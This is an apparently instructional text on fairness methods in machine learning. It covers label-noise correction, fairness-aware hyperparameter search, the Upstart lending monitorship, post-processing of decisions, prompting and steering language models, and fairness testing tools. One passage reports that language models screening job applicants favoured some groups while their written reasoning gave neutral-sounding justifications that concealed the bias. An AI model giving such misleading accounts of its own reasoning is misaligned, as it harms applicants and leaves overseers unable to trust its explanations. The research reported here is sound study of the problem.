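Suppose 40 of the 240 recorded defaulters in group B would have repaid if debt collectors had given them as much time as late payers in group A. Group B then really has 200 repayers and 200 defaulters. A model that satisfies equalized odds on the true outcomes might approve 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. If the 40 mislabeled people resemble other repayers, it approves 32 of them, along with 40 of the 200 real defaulters. Measured against the records, the model approves 72 of group B's 240 defaulters, or 30%, compared with 20% in group A.

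Under a constraint on the recorded labels, this would count as favoritism toward group B. To satisfy the constraint without changing the true positive rates, the model would have to approve only 8% of the real defaulters in group B. It would then pass the check but have a true gap of 12 percentage points that did not exist before.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, found that such constraints can also harm the group with correct labels. They switched 30% of women's labels at random in the Adult training data and left men's labels unchanged. A model without a constraint was 80.4% accurate on men, but using the reductions method to enforce equal true positive rates lowered this to 73.0%. The share of high-earning men classified as low earners rose from 47% to 84%.

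They propose estimating how often labels are wrong in each group and correcting for it in training. In the lender's case, 20% of group B's true repayers have the wrong label. The corrected training objective would add a penalty of 1.25 for refusing a recorded repayer in group B and subtract 0.25 for approving one. Over all 200 true repayers, including the 40 mislabeled ones, the total penalty would then be the same as with correct labels.

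In a test on the Adult dataset with different error rates for men and women, this correction reduced the largest gap in true or false positive rates from 8.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy stayed at 76%, compared with 84% for a model trained on the original labels. On the German Credit dataset, however, it increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.1 points.

The main weakness of the correction is that Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates with a preliminary model trained on the same faulty records. Massaging shares this weakness. Their experiments mostly used random errors they had added themselves, which are easier to correct than systematic bias. When they applied the correction to the Adult dataset without adding errors, the gap grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points and accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. The lender should therefore look for outside evidence of wrong labels, such as a review of the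 collectors' files, before correcting for them.

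## Training: tuning settings and choosing among models

A team can also narrow a gap between groups without adding a penalty or constraint, by training many ordinary models and choosing among them. This is possible because models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. The lender's present model makes 218 errors on the 1,000 test applicants. Suppose a second model also makes 218:

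| | Present model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repayers refused in group A | 54 | 65 |
| Repayers refused in group B | 56 | 40 |
| Defaulters approved in group A | 72 | 65 |
| Defaulters approved in group B | 36 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.20 | 0.07 |

An algorithm that minimizes total errors ranks these models equally. A minor setting that makes the model rely more on district or on savings may determine which one the lender gets.

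The team needs to know which group each person belongs to only when it compares the finished candidates. Black and colleagues expect this use to attract less legal scrutiny than a fairness constraint. The catalog by Voria and colleagues lists model comparison under validation, but teams usually compare candidates during training, while they can still change the settings.

### How a search works

The settings in question are hyperparameters, which developers fix before training because the algorithm can't learn them from the data. One example is the number of questions a decision tree may ask in a row. A simple search has six steps:

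1. Choose which settings to vary, and over what range.
2. Train a model with each combination of settings.
3. Measure each model's accuracy and gap on validation data, which are records kept out of training.
4. Keep only the models on the Pareto front.
5. Choose the model with the smallest gap whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the best.
6. Measure that model once on test data that played no part in the search.

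Suppose the lender varies two settings of a decision tree and gets these invented results:

| Questions in a row | Minimum borrowers per final branch | Accuracy | Equal opportunity difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 78.6% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 78.3% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 20 | 78.0% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 5 | 77.8% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 20 | 76.9% | 0.09 |

The lender can rule out the fourth model because the third is better on both measures. It would choose the third model with a tolerance of one percentage point and the last with a tolerance of two, so it should set the tolerance before it sees the results.

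### How much tuning can change

Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, measured how much settings alone can change a gap. Their tool, Parfait-ML, starts from a software library's default settings and repeatedly makes small random changes, looking for both the fairest and the least fair settings. The gaps below are for the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and cover models within one percentage point of the best accuracy for their type.

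| Type of model | Best accuracy | Smallest equal opportunity difference | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | 0.001 | 0.230 |
| Support vector machine | 81.3% | 0.000 | 0.177 |
| Discriminant analysis | 80.2% | 0.000 | 0.137 |
| Decision tree | 84.9% | 0.055 | 0.181 |
| Random forest | 85.7% | 0.075 | 0.230 |

A team that looked only at accuracy could therefore end up with a gap anywhere in a wide range. The two most accurate types of model never reached a gap near zero at that level of accuracy, so choosing a model type involved a trade-off that tuning did not remove.

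Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found two random forest settings that mattered for fairness on all four datasets they studied. Gaps between groups tended to be larger when each tree could consider only a few features at a time, and when the final branches had to contain many people. They suggest that large branches favor the majority because small groups get outvoted within them. They found no setting with a consistent effect for support vector machines, so advice about settings may not carry over to another model or dataset.

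They also compared six minutes of tuning with the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, which adjusts penalties for unfairness until a model meets a fairness limit. Tuning reduced the equal opportunity difference in 23 of 24 cases and lowered accuracy in one. The reductions method reduced it in 18 and lowered accuracy in 11.

This comparison overstates the benefit of tuning, because Parfait-ML picked its settings using the same validation records on which the researchers then measured the gap. For German Credit, there were only 250 of those records. One random forest had a reported gap of 0.1 percentage points, which is smaller than the 0.4 points that one person out of 250 represents. Two other models had a gap of zero and an accuracy of 70.4%, which a model could achieve on that dataset by approving everyone. The eight COMPAS cases are also doubtful, because the tuned models were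 about 97% accurate. Chakraborty and colleagues reached only 64% on COMPAS with logistic regression, so a column in the newer study's data may have revealed the outcome.

In the six-minute test, tuning the random forest on Adult reduced the gap between men and women only from 5.4 to 5.0 points. Combining tuning with the reductions method reduced it to 0.1 points, but accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.4%.

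### Searching with a limit on the gap

Trying settings at random wastes time if few of them produce an acceptable model. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, use the results so far to decide what to try next. One statistical model predicts the error that untried settings would produce, and another predicts the gap. The method then tries the settings with the highest value of

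expected reduction in error × probability that the gap is within the limit.

Suppose one combination of settings is expected to reduce the error by 0.010 but has a 20% chance of meeting the limit, while another is expected to reduce it by 0.004 and has an 80% chance. Multiplying each expected reduction by its chance gives 0.0020 and 0.0032, so the method tries the second combination. Until it has found an acceptable model, the method chooses settings only by their chance of meeting the limit.

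Perrone and colleagues tuned random forests on the Adult dataset, limiting the statistical parity difference to 0.05. Their method found a good model five times as fast as random search. In one illustrative run, ordinary Bayesian optimization, which optimizes only accuracy, never found a model within this limit. Random search found one, but it was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everybody.

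The method works with any type of model and any measure of fairness, so it suits automated model selection, where software trains and compares candidates with little human help. Perrone and colleagues released their code through AutoGluon, an open-source tool for this purpose.

Building the constraint into training still gave lower error than tuning alone. With linear models and a limit of 0.10, a method designed for such models had an error of 16.4% on Adult, compared with 17.5% for tuning. On COMPAS, the errors were 28.5% and 30.7%. Tuning beat adversarial training on Adult, but the adversarial model had probably failed to train properly, a known problem with that method. Its error was 23.7%, the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

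Settings that control regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, tended to affect the gap most. Perrone and colleagues suggest that strong regularization reduces the weight a model puts on the sensitive attribute and its proxies. But it also reduces the other weights. At the extreme, every weight is zero and everyone gets the same decision, which satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds but is useless to a lender. Regularization also does not reliably narrow the gap. Requiring large final branches is a form of regularization, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues linked it to larger gaps in random forests.

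### Well-tuned ordinary models

If tuning can narrow a gap, comparing a new fairness method with a badly tuned ordinary model will exaggerate the method's benefit. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested this on seven image datasets. Most fairness methods did not significantly outperform a carefully tuned ordinary model once accuracy was taken into account. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of images, often improved both fairness and accuracy.

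The optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's weights) and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) were the settings that mattered most. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, mattered less. Tan and colleagues also tested large models that handle both images and text, and found only a weak relationship between model size and fairness.

One way to choose among ordinary models is to find the best accuracy any of them achieved for each group, then take the model that comes closest to both figures. A fairness method then counts as harmless only if it doesn't reduce accuracy for either group. The lender would need to apply this rule to true positive rates instead, because the gap in its present model barely shows up in accuracy.

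### Lucky runs and lucky test data

Training the same type of model twice, with the same settings and data, can produce two different models. Many algorithms use random starting values, process records in random order or train on random samples. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

A single run can therefore make the wrong settings look better. Suppose the lender trains five models with settings X and gets gaps of 0.14, 0.19, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.14, then trains five with settings Y and gets 0.16, 0.12, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.13. X has the smaller gap in the first run, but its average is 0.15, compared with 0.13 for Y. Averages show which settings tend to produce smaller gaps, but the lender will use only one of the models, so it also has to test that model.

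The test data add a separate source of luck. With the lender's 1,000 test applicants, chance alone gives the measured equal opportunity difference a standard deviation of about 0.04. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true gap of 0.20 and chance affects each one independently. The best-looking candidate will then show a gap of about 0.12 on average, and the best of 100 will show about 0.09. On new applicants, the gap will return to 0.20. (In practice the effect is usually smaller, because candidates tested on the same people share some of the same luck.)

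A longer search makes this problem worse. Parfait-ML found hundreds of acceptable configurations for some tasks and tens of thousands for others. Perrone and colleagues reported errors measured on the same validation data that had guided their search. Neither set of results shows how much of the improvement would hold for new people. The sixth step of the search measures this, provided the team doesn't use the same test data to choose again.

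### The search at Upstart

Under American law, this kind of search can determine whether a lender may keep its model. If a model disproportionately harms a protected group, the lender has to show that it serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the model may be illegal if there is a "less discriminatory alternative", another model that serves the same need with less harm to the group.

The most detailed public account of such a search is in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report by Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that served as the outside monitor. The firm began looking for alternatives because Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants'.

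The monitor tuned hyperparameters as well as searching over features, although Black and colleagues describe the search as one over features alone. An optimization program proposed combinations of Upstart's existing features, and the team trained models on these and compared error and approval rates. Trying every combination is rarely practical, because even 20 features give more than a million combinations, which would take about two years at one minute each.

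Relman Colfax focused on two of the resulting models. Upstart's error measure combines mistakes in predicting default and early repayment, and a lower score is better.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 90%. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's original model was exactly right about every borrower. Upstart's usual error score is confidential, so outsiders can't convert the 4.8 points into a percentage loss of accuracy. Model 2 was as good as the original at predicting default alone.

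The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not already replaced its own model. Black and colleagues blame the delay on a blind search at a single point in development and argue that tracing the cause of the gap first might have been faster. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), attributes the delay to measures to protect confidential information, which made the tests much slower than a company's internal tests would be.

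The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative may lose. The monitor set the limit at the standard error of the original model's average score across five parts of the data, which was 10 points. Upstart wanted to compare the two models on each part. Suppose the original model's errors on the five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. The alternative's average is 5 higher, and the standard error of the original's average is about 7, so the alternative would be acceptable under the monitor's rule. Upstart's comparison would show that the alternative makes 5 more errors on every part.

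Upstart's method is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, but neither it nor the monitor's limit shows whether a small loss of accuracy matters to the business. The monitor's limit also shrinks as a company does more testing. With 15 parts instead of five, the limit would be about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely pass. The estimated effect on profit is more relevant to the legal question, despite its assumptions. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative must match the original exactly, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one.

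The monitor also tested whether the loss of accuracy would persist on later loans. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the original period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had used data from that later period, among others, to decide which features to remove, so this was not an independent test.

All of these models were trained only on loans that Upstart had approved and applicants had accepted, so a longer search through features and settings could not have shown which applicants Upstart had been wrong to reject.

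## After training: adjusting the decisions of a finished model

A lender that can't retrain its model can still use post-processing, which adjusts the model's decisions, usually by group. Post-processing controls who gets a loan more directly than any other fairness practice, but it adds no information about the applicants. If two applicants in the same group have the same score and only one would repay, no adjustment can help the lender tell which one.

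### Equalized odds from yes/no decisions

The best-known method comes from the paper that introduced equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues let the new decision depend only on the old decision, the applicant's group and chance. For each group, the lender chooses the share p of approvals it will keep and the share q of refusals it will overturn. It picks the people at random, so the group's rates become

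new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR).

The lender's model has a false positive rate of 0.30 and a true positive rate of 0.85 in group A, or (0.30, 0.85) for short, and (0.15, 0.65) in group B. Canceling approvals moves a group's point in a straight line toward (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone. Overturning refusals moves it toward (1, 1), where the lender approves everyone. Equalized odds requires a point that both groups can reach. The most accurate one lies where A's line down to (0, 0) crosses B's line up to (1, 1):

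(0.85/0.30) × FPR = 0.65 + (0.35/0.85) × (FPR − 0.15).

The solution is a false positive rate of about 0.243 and a true positive rate of about 0.688. To get there, the lender keeps 0.243/0.30 = 81% of A's approvals and grants (0.243 − 0.15)/0.85 = 11% of B's refusals. On average, this gives:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repayers approved | 306 | 248 | 104 | 110 |
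| Defaulters approved | 72 | 58 | 36 | 58 |

Accuracy falls from 78.2% to about 72.1%. The gaps close mainly because 58 creditworthy people in group A lose their loans, while only six in group B gain one. Another 22 people in group B get loans and default.

The calculation needs only the counts of correct and incorrect decisions in each group, so a lender could do it without seeing the model or anyone's application.

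### Separate thresholds on a score

Random changes are wasteful when the lender also has scores, because a refused applicant with a score of 0.48 is more likely to repay than one with 0.10. Suppose the lender approves scores above 0.50, and 80 of the 260 refused applicants in group B scored between 0.35 and 0.50. Of these, 32 would repay and 48 would default. Approving all 80 would raise B's true positive rate to 0.85, the same as A's.

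| Way to approve 32 more repayers in group B | Extra defaulters approved | Accuracy afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant 57% of refusals at random | 117 | 69.7% |
| Lower B's threshold to 0.35 | 48 | 76.6% |

Nobody in group A loses a loan either way. If the score varies smoothly, equal opportunity never requires random decisions, because each group can have its own threshold that gives the desired true positive rate.

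Equalized odds is harder to achieve because one threshold per group has to match two rates. If no choice of single thresholds does this well, the lender uses two thresholds within a group, approving everyone above the higher one and a random share of those between the two. The result can be no better than the score allows for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this limit as a useful incentive, because the lender can recover its losses by predicting that group better.

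"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimates the cost of each rule using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. It assumes that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of avoiding default.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
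| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

These figures come from a simplified model of lending, in which default meant falling 90 days behind on any debt, not just the new loan.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that if a score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that satisfy equalized odds. Real scores may be much worse than the best possible one. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) found that when the model can use all the features, building equalized odds into training is never worse than adding it afterward and is generally better. This result applies to ideal models, but an experiment with 11,000 trained models favored post-processing.

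Hardt and colleagues recommend first investing in better features and more data, and using their method only when that is no longer an option.

### Reject-option classification

Another method changes only borderline decisions. *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) bases it on a theory of prejudice in which a loan officer, for example, judges an applicant's merits, then unconsciously adds or subtracts a little for the applicant's group. This changes the outcome only for people near the cutoff, so the method corrects those decisions.

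The lender sets a margin of η = 0.05 around its threshold of 0.50. Among applicants who score between 0.45 and 0.55, it approves everyone in group B and refuses everyone in group A. For a single model, this is the same as using a threshold of 0.45 for B and 0.55 for A. A second version relabels people on whom several models disagree.

Kamiran and colleagues also separate out the part of a gap between groups that other facts explain. Suppose a university admits 20% of applicants to medicine and 60% to engineering, whatever their sex. If 80% of women and 20% of men apply to medicine, and the rest apply to engineering, the university admits 28% of women and 52% of men. The choice of program explains the whole 24-point gap, so Kamiran and colleagues would not count it as illegal discrimination. They accept that experts may disagree about which facts are legitimate explanations.

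### Keeping scores calibrated

Equalizing error rates can make the same decision or score mean different things for different groups. After the random adjustment, 81% of the people approved in group A would repay, but only 65% in group B. This matters most when a person reads the score. If a risk score of 0.6 meant different levels of risk for Black and white defendants, a judge would have a reason to take race into account.

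Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, looked for a compromise that keeps scores calibrated in each group and equalizes only one kind of error. They measure errors by average scores. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people who default, and the generalized false negative rate is one minus the average score of people who repay. In a calibrated model, for a group with base rate μ,

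generalized FNR = [(1 − μ)/μ] × generalized FPR.

The multiplier is 0.67 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so the groups can match on both rates only if both rates are zero.

To match on one rate, the lender withholds information about the group with the lower error. Suppose repayers score 0.70 on average in A and 0.64 in B, which gives generalized false negative rates of 0.30 and 0.36. The lender gives a random share α of group A the group's base rate, 0.60, instead of their own scores. For those people the rate is 0.40, so

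α = (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30) = 60%.

The scores stay calibrated because 60% of the people who now have a score of 0.60 will repay. But the lender has discarded what it knew about most of group A, and the gap in generalized false positive rates has grown from 0.21 to 0.30. With a threshold of 0.50, the lender would also approve everyone whose score it replaced, which would raise A's true positive rate from 0.85 to 0.94 and widen the gap in decisions.

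Withholding scores sometimes cannot close the gap between groups. If repayers in group B averaged a score of 0.55, for example, their rate would be 0.45, but replacing every score in A would raise A's rate only to 0.40. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalize generalized false positive rates. On Adult, they could equalize false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates widened. The compromise did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where the two age groups already had almost equal error costs.

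Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated method can do better unless the underlying predictions improve, and they suggest that it may be wiser to choose one goal. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) later proved that calibrated scores can sometimes give equal error rates with the same cutoff for both groups. The two results don't conflict, because the later one concerns errors in decisions made at a cutoff, not average scores.

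### Objections and replies

Many people would object if a lender cancelled loans at random, and Pleiss and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method. Using a separate threshold for each group avoids this problem for equal opportunity, but not always for equalized odds.

Post-processing usually requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, but the records may be wrong. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) studies this problem. Suppose the lender calculated its 81% and 11% from accurate records, but then recorded the wrong group for a random 10% of new applicants. Gaps of about 0.03 would reappear in both error rates.

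Using a person's group membership to adjust decisions can be illegal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Reject-option classification faces the same difficulty. Kamiran and colleagues say that the law bars the use of sensitive attributes in training and prediction. Their model omits these attributes, but their relabeling step depends on them.

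Hardt and colleagues defend separate thresholds on moral grounds. When a model predicts poorly for one group, creditworthy people in that group bear the burden of its uncertainty. Separate thresholds shift that burden to the lender, which can do something to reduce it. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't protect a lender under current law. An American lender would be safer searching for a less discriminatory model that doesn't use group membership in its decisions.

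*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects to "levelling down", making groups equal by making one worse off without helping the other. This can easily happen. In the lending example, if the lender wants only equal opportunity and has only yes/no decisions to work with, the most accurate adjustment cancels 24% of group A's approvals without helping group B.

That result depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. If the lender counted refusing a repayer as 1.5 times as bad as approving a defaulter, the best adjustment would leave group A's decisions unchanged and approve 57% of the group B applicants the model had refused. But lenders often have the opposite priorities, since a default can cost more than a good loan earns. The minimum true positive rate in the lender's requirement is therefore a more reliable safeguard. Levelling down is also less of an objection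 where places are limited, because one group can then gain only if another loses.

### Models bought from a vendor

For organizations that can't change a model they bought, *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes training a separate "fairness adjuster" that adds a correction to the model's predictions. On the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, the adjuster achieved nearly the same balance of fairness and accuracy as adversarial training of the whole model.

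*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a test in a more realistic setting. The researchers studied early warning systems, which colleges use to identify new students who may not finish their programs so that advisors can contact them. They had records of 168,550 students at an Ontario college that used a vendor's platform. They couldn't experiment on the operational system, so they built a similar model and treated it as if they could not inspect or retrain it.

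The model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. Wrongly predicting success does the most harm here, because a struggling student then never appears on an advisor's list. The researchers tested six adjustments on 42,138 students. The table shows one result for each.

| Adjustment | Attribute | Predictions changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip predictions with high "bias scores" | Gender | 4,842 | The share of struggling students missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men |
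| Set group thresholds so that half of each group is predicted to succeed | Residency | 15,485 | More than half of all students were flagged |
| Reject option | Residency | 1,141 | The gap in predicted success grew from 16 to 21 points |
| Correct predictions using a substitute model | Residency | 706 | The gap grew from 16 to 20 points |
| Choose a new threshold for everyone | Residency | 942 | The gap shrank from 16 to 12 points, but the system missed more struggling domestic students |
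| Recalibrate scores by group | Residency | 0 | Nothing changed |

The first adjustment nearly eliminated the gap in true positive rates between men and women, so it would look successful on a dashboard. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where the measure improves while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. A seventh method was unusable because it handled only two groups at a time and would have taken months to run.

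Some of these failures came from how the researchers set up the methods. They chose the 50% target, and one closer to the usual success rate would have flagged fewer students. Their versions of the reject option and the substitute-model method assumed that the smallest group was disadvantaged, so they favored international students, whose predictions were already more favorable. When the researchers instead favored the group with the lowest predicted success, the reject option cut the gap to about 9 points but missed more struggling domestic students, and the substitute-model method changed nothing. The researchers also didn't test the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues.

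The study is still a useful warning, because a college that bought such an adjustment might never learn which group it favored. It is also unclear which group was at a disadvantage under the original predictions, because a prediction of success, though favorable, keeps a student away from help. The college would have to settle this before choosing an adjustment, and find out whether international students really did finish more often or the model was overrating them.

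### Prompts and language models

A company that screens job applicants with another firm's language model can simply tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked on short, artificial cases. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates, despite four different anti-bias prompts. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias.

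Prompts were also unreliable in other experiments, though the bias didn't always favor the same groups. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Google's open model Gemma favored white and Asian job applicants over Black and Latino ones. Telling it that discrimination was illegal and unethical more than doubled the bias in hiring. Other prompts seemed to reduce bias, but only by making the model reject far more applicants. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompts, and neither consistently reduced gender bias.

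Removing demographic information from a model's input can work better than telling the model to ignore it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women when scoring applicants in a Japanese setting. Instructing the models to disregard gender didn't reduce the bias in any of them, but deleting the applicant's name removed nearly all of it. Deleting names won't always be enough, since Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to the name of a historically Black college.

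Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal values. They compared a model's average values for text about, say, Black and white people, and used the difference to find a direction that represents race. While the model processed a resume, they moved its values to the midpoint along that direction. The remaining bias was usually under 1% and always below 2.5%, with little loss of general ability in most models. But this method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

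Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, need only the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. A lender using their method would work in four steps:

1. Ask the language model whether each past applicant will repay, and which group the applicant probably belongs to if they repay and if they default.
2. Record the probability of each answer.
3. Correct these probabilities using the applicants' actual groups and outcomes.
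4. Train a small classifier on the corrected probabilities, with a fairness constraint.

They tested the method on five datasets with three open models and OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. When there were few training records, the resulting classifiers outperformed fair classifiers trained directly on the original tables. Unlike a prompt, the method lets the lender set a numerical limit on the gap and adjust it if the results miss the target.

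New applicants don't have to state their race or sex, because the language model estimates it from the rest of the application. This solves the problem of missing demographic records, but the decision still depends on the estimate, so the legal risk may remain.

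## Testing: searching for inputs that are treated unfairly

A gap between groups is a difference between averages, so it can look acceptable even when a model decides some applications differently because of the applicant's group. Fairness testing searches for those cases. The approach comes from software testing, in which a tester runs a program on chosen inputs and checks each output against the right one. Testers call the rule that determines the right output an oracle.

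A software test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. A tax calculator's output can be checked against the tax rules, but nobody knows whether an invented loan applicant would repay. Fairness testers therefore compare a loan model's decisions on two applicants who differ only in their recorded group. If the model approves one and refuses the other, the test fails, whichever decision was right.

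### Themis

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, turned this idea into a tool named Themis. A lender would use it like this:

1. List the permitted values of each feature, such as ages from 18 to 80.
2. Let Themis create an applicant by choosing each value at random, and record the model's decision.
3. Change only the applicant's group and run the model again.
4. Count a failure if the decision changes.
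5. Repeat until the margin of error is small enough.

If 70 decisions change among 1,000 generated applicants, the failure rate is 7%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models trained on the Adult and German Credit data, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. One decision tree, designed to ignore gender on Adult, had a gap of only 0.5 percentage points between men and women among the generated people, but changing the recorded gender changed the prediction for 11.3% of them. The gap was small because these changes nearly canceled out, with about 5.9% of people doing better as one gender and 5.4% as the other. Changing the recorded race changed 38.4% of the same tree's predictions. Apart from logistic regression, the models designed for fairness typically failed more often than ordinary ones.

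High scores are harder to interpret when attributes have many values. One ordinary model failed for 98.1% of people when Themis varied race and country together. Themis counts a failure if any combination of the two changes the prediction, and the Adult dataset includes dozens of countries, so treating one country differently could be enough to produce a score this high.

Testing every set of attributes would take a huge number of runs, but Themis can skip many of the sets. If varying gender alone alters 10% of decisions, varying both gender and race must alter at least 10%. So once a set of attributes exceeds the lender's limit, Themis doesn't test any larger set that contains it. This cut the number of tests by an average factor of 148, though a few very large savings raised that average (the geometric mean was 26).

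### What changing the group can show

A model that doesn't take group membership as an input scores 0% on this test, whatever its effect on the groups. Suppose the lender approves every applicant whose income is above a certain threshold, and 63% of applicants in group A and 35% in group B earn more than that. Changing the recorded group never changes a decision, yet the statistical parity difference is 0.28, the same as in the lender's current model.

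Themis can't detect the gap because it tests every generated person as a member of each group. The two generated groups therefore have identical incomes, unlike the groups of real applicants, and the gap between the generated groups can't exceed the failure rate.

Some methods for closing a gap between groups also fail the test by design. When the lender lowered group B's threshold to 0.35 to achieve equal opportunity, it approved 80 more applicants. If the score itself ignores group, the lender would have refused all 80 had they been in group A, so they all count as failures. A lender that uses separate thresholds to achieve equal opportunity has to accept such failures.

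Unlike counterfactual fairness, the test changes only a person's recorded race and leaves their schooling, income and address as they are. It can therefore detect direct discrimination, where a model refuses one of two otherwise identical applicants, but it is little help in detecting discrimination through proxies.

A tester can instead change related features together. For the lender, this might mean changing the district along with the group. Galhotra and colleagues say that FairML, a tool that works this way, can mask some discrimination but finds cases more likely to occur in the real world. With this approach, someone has to decide how much of the difference between districts to attribute to group membership, a difficulty that counterfactual fairness also faces.

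### Faster searches

Random testing is slow when failures are rare. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed several ways to find more failures with the same effort.

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, which tries random inputs and then searches near the ones the model treats unfairly. Small changes to an input seldom change how a model behaves, so inputs close to an unfairly treated one are likely to be treated unfairly too. Aequitas changes one non-protected feature at a time, usually by one unit, and learns which changes keep producing unfairly treated inputs.

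*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) adapts symbolic execution, a technique that explores the different paths through a program. A loan model has no readable paths, so the method builds a small decision tree that imitates the model near one applicant. Suppose the tree approves people with an income above $30,000, debts below $10,000 and savings above $2,000. The method reverses one condition, such as the one on savings, and a solver creates an applicant who meets the new set of conditions. It then changes that applicant's group and compares the model's decisions. If they differ, the method reverses conditions that matter little, to find similar applicants. Otherwise it reverses important ones, to find applicants who are less alike. The team also published the method as *Black box fairness testing of machine learning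 models* (2019).

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents ADF, a tool that uses gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would change a neural network's output. Suppose an applicant scores 0.44 as a member of group A and 0.40 as a member of group B, so the lender refuses both versions. If the gradient shows that savings raise the score fastest, ADF increases the savings in both versions. When the scores reach 0.52 and 0.48, the lender approves only the group A version.

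| Method | What the tester needs | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aequitas | The model's predictions | 9.6 times as many failures as random testing |
| Symbolic execution | The model's predictions | 3.72 times as many failures as Themis |
| ADF | The network's internal workings | 25 times as many failures as Aequitas, and 6.5 times as many as symbolic execution in 500 seconds |

These factors come from different models and datasets, so multiplying them would be meaningless. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also wrote their own version of the symbolic method because its code wasn't public.

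More recent tools need less access to the model or change inputs more selectively. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) describes a search that needs only the model's predicted probabilities. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) adds a step to existing tools that finds the non-sensitive feature with the most direct causal link to the sensitive attribute and uses it to guide the changes to inputs. This step improved the tools in over 93% of 1,296 cases and significantly outperformed ranking features by correlation in 64% of cases.

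The number of failures a guided search finds is a poor measure of how unfair a model is, because the search concentrates on inputs that are likely to fail. For a model designed to be fair, 70% of the inputs Aequitas generated were failures, compared with 3.5% in random testing. ADF found 256,980 failures by age in a census task with 32,561 training records, and many of those inputs must have been close variants of one another. A team should estimate the failure rate from random samples and use guided searches to find examples to study.

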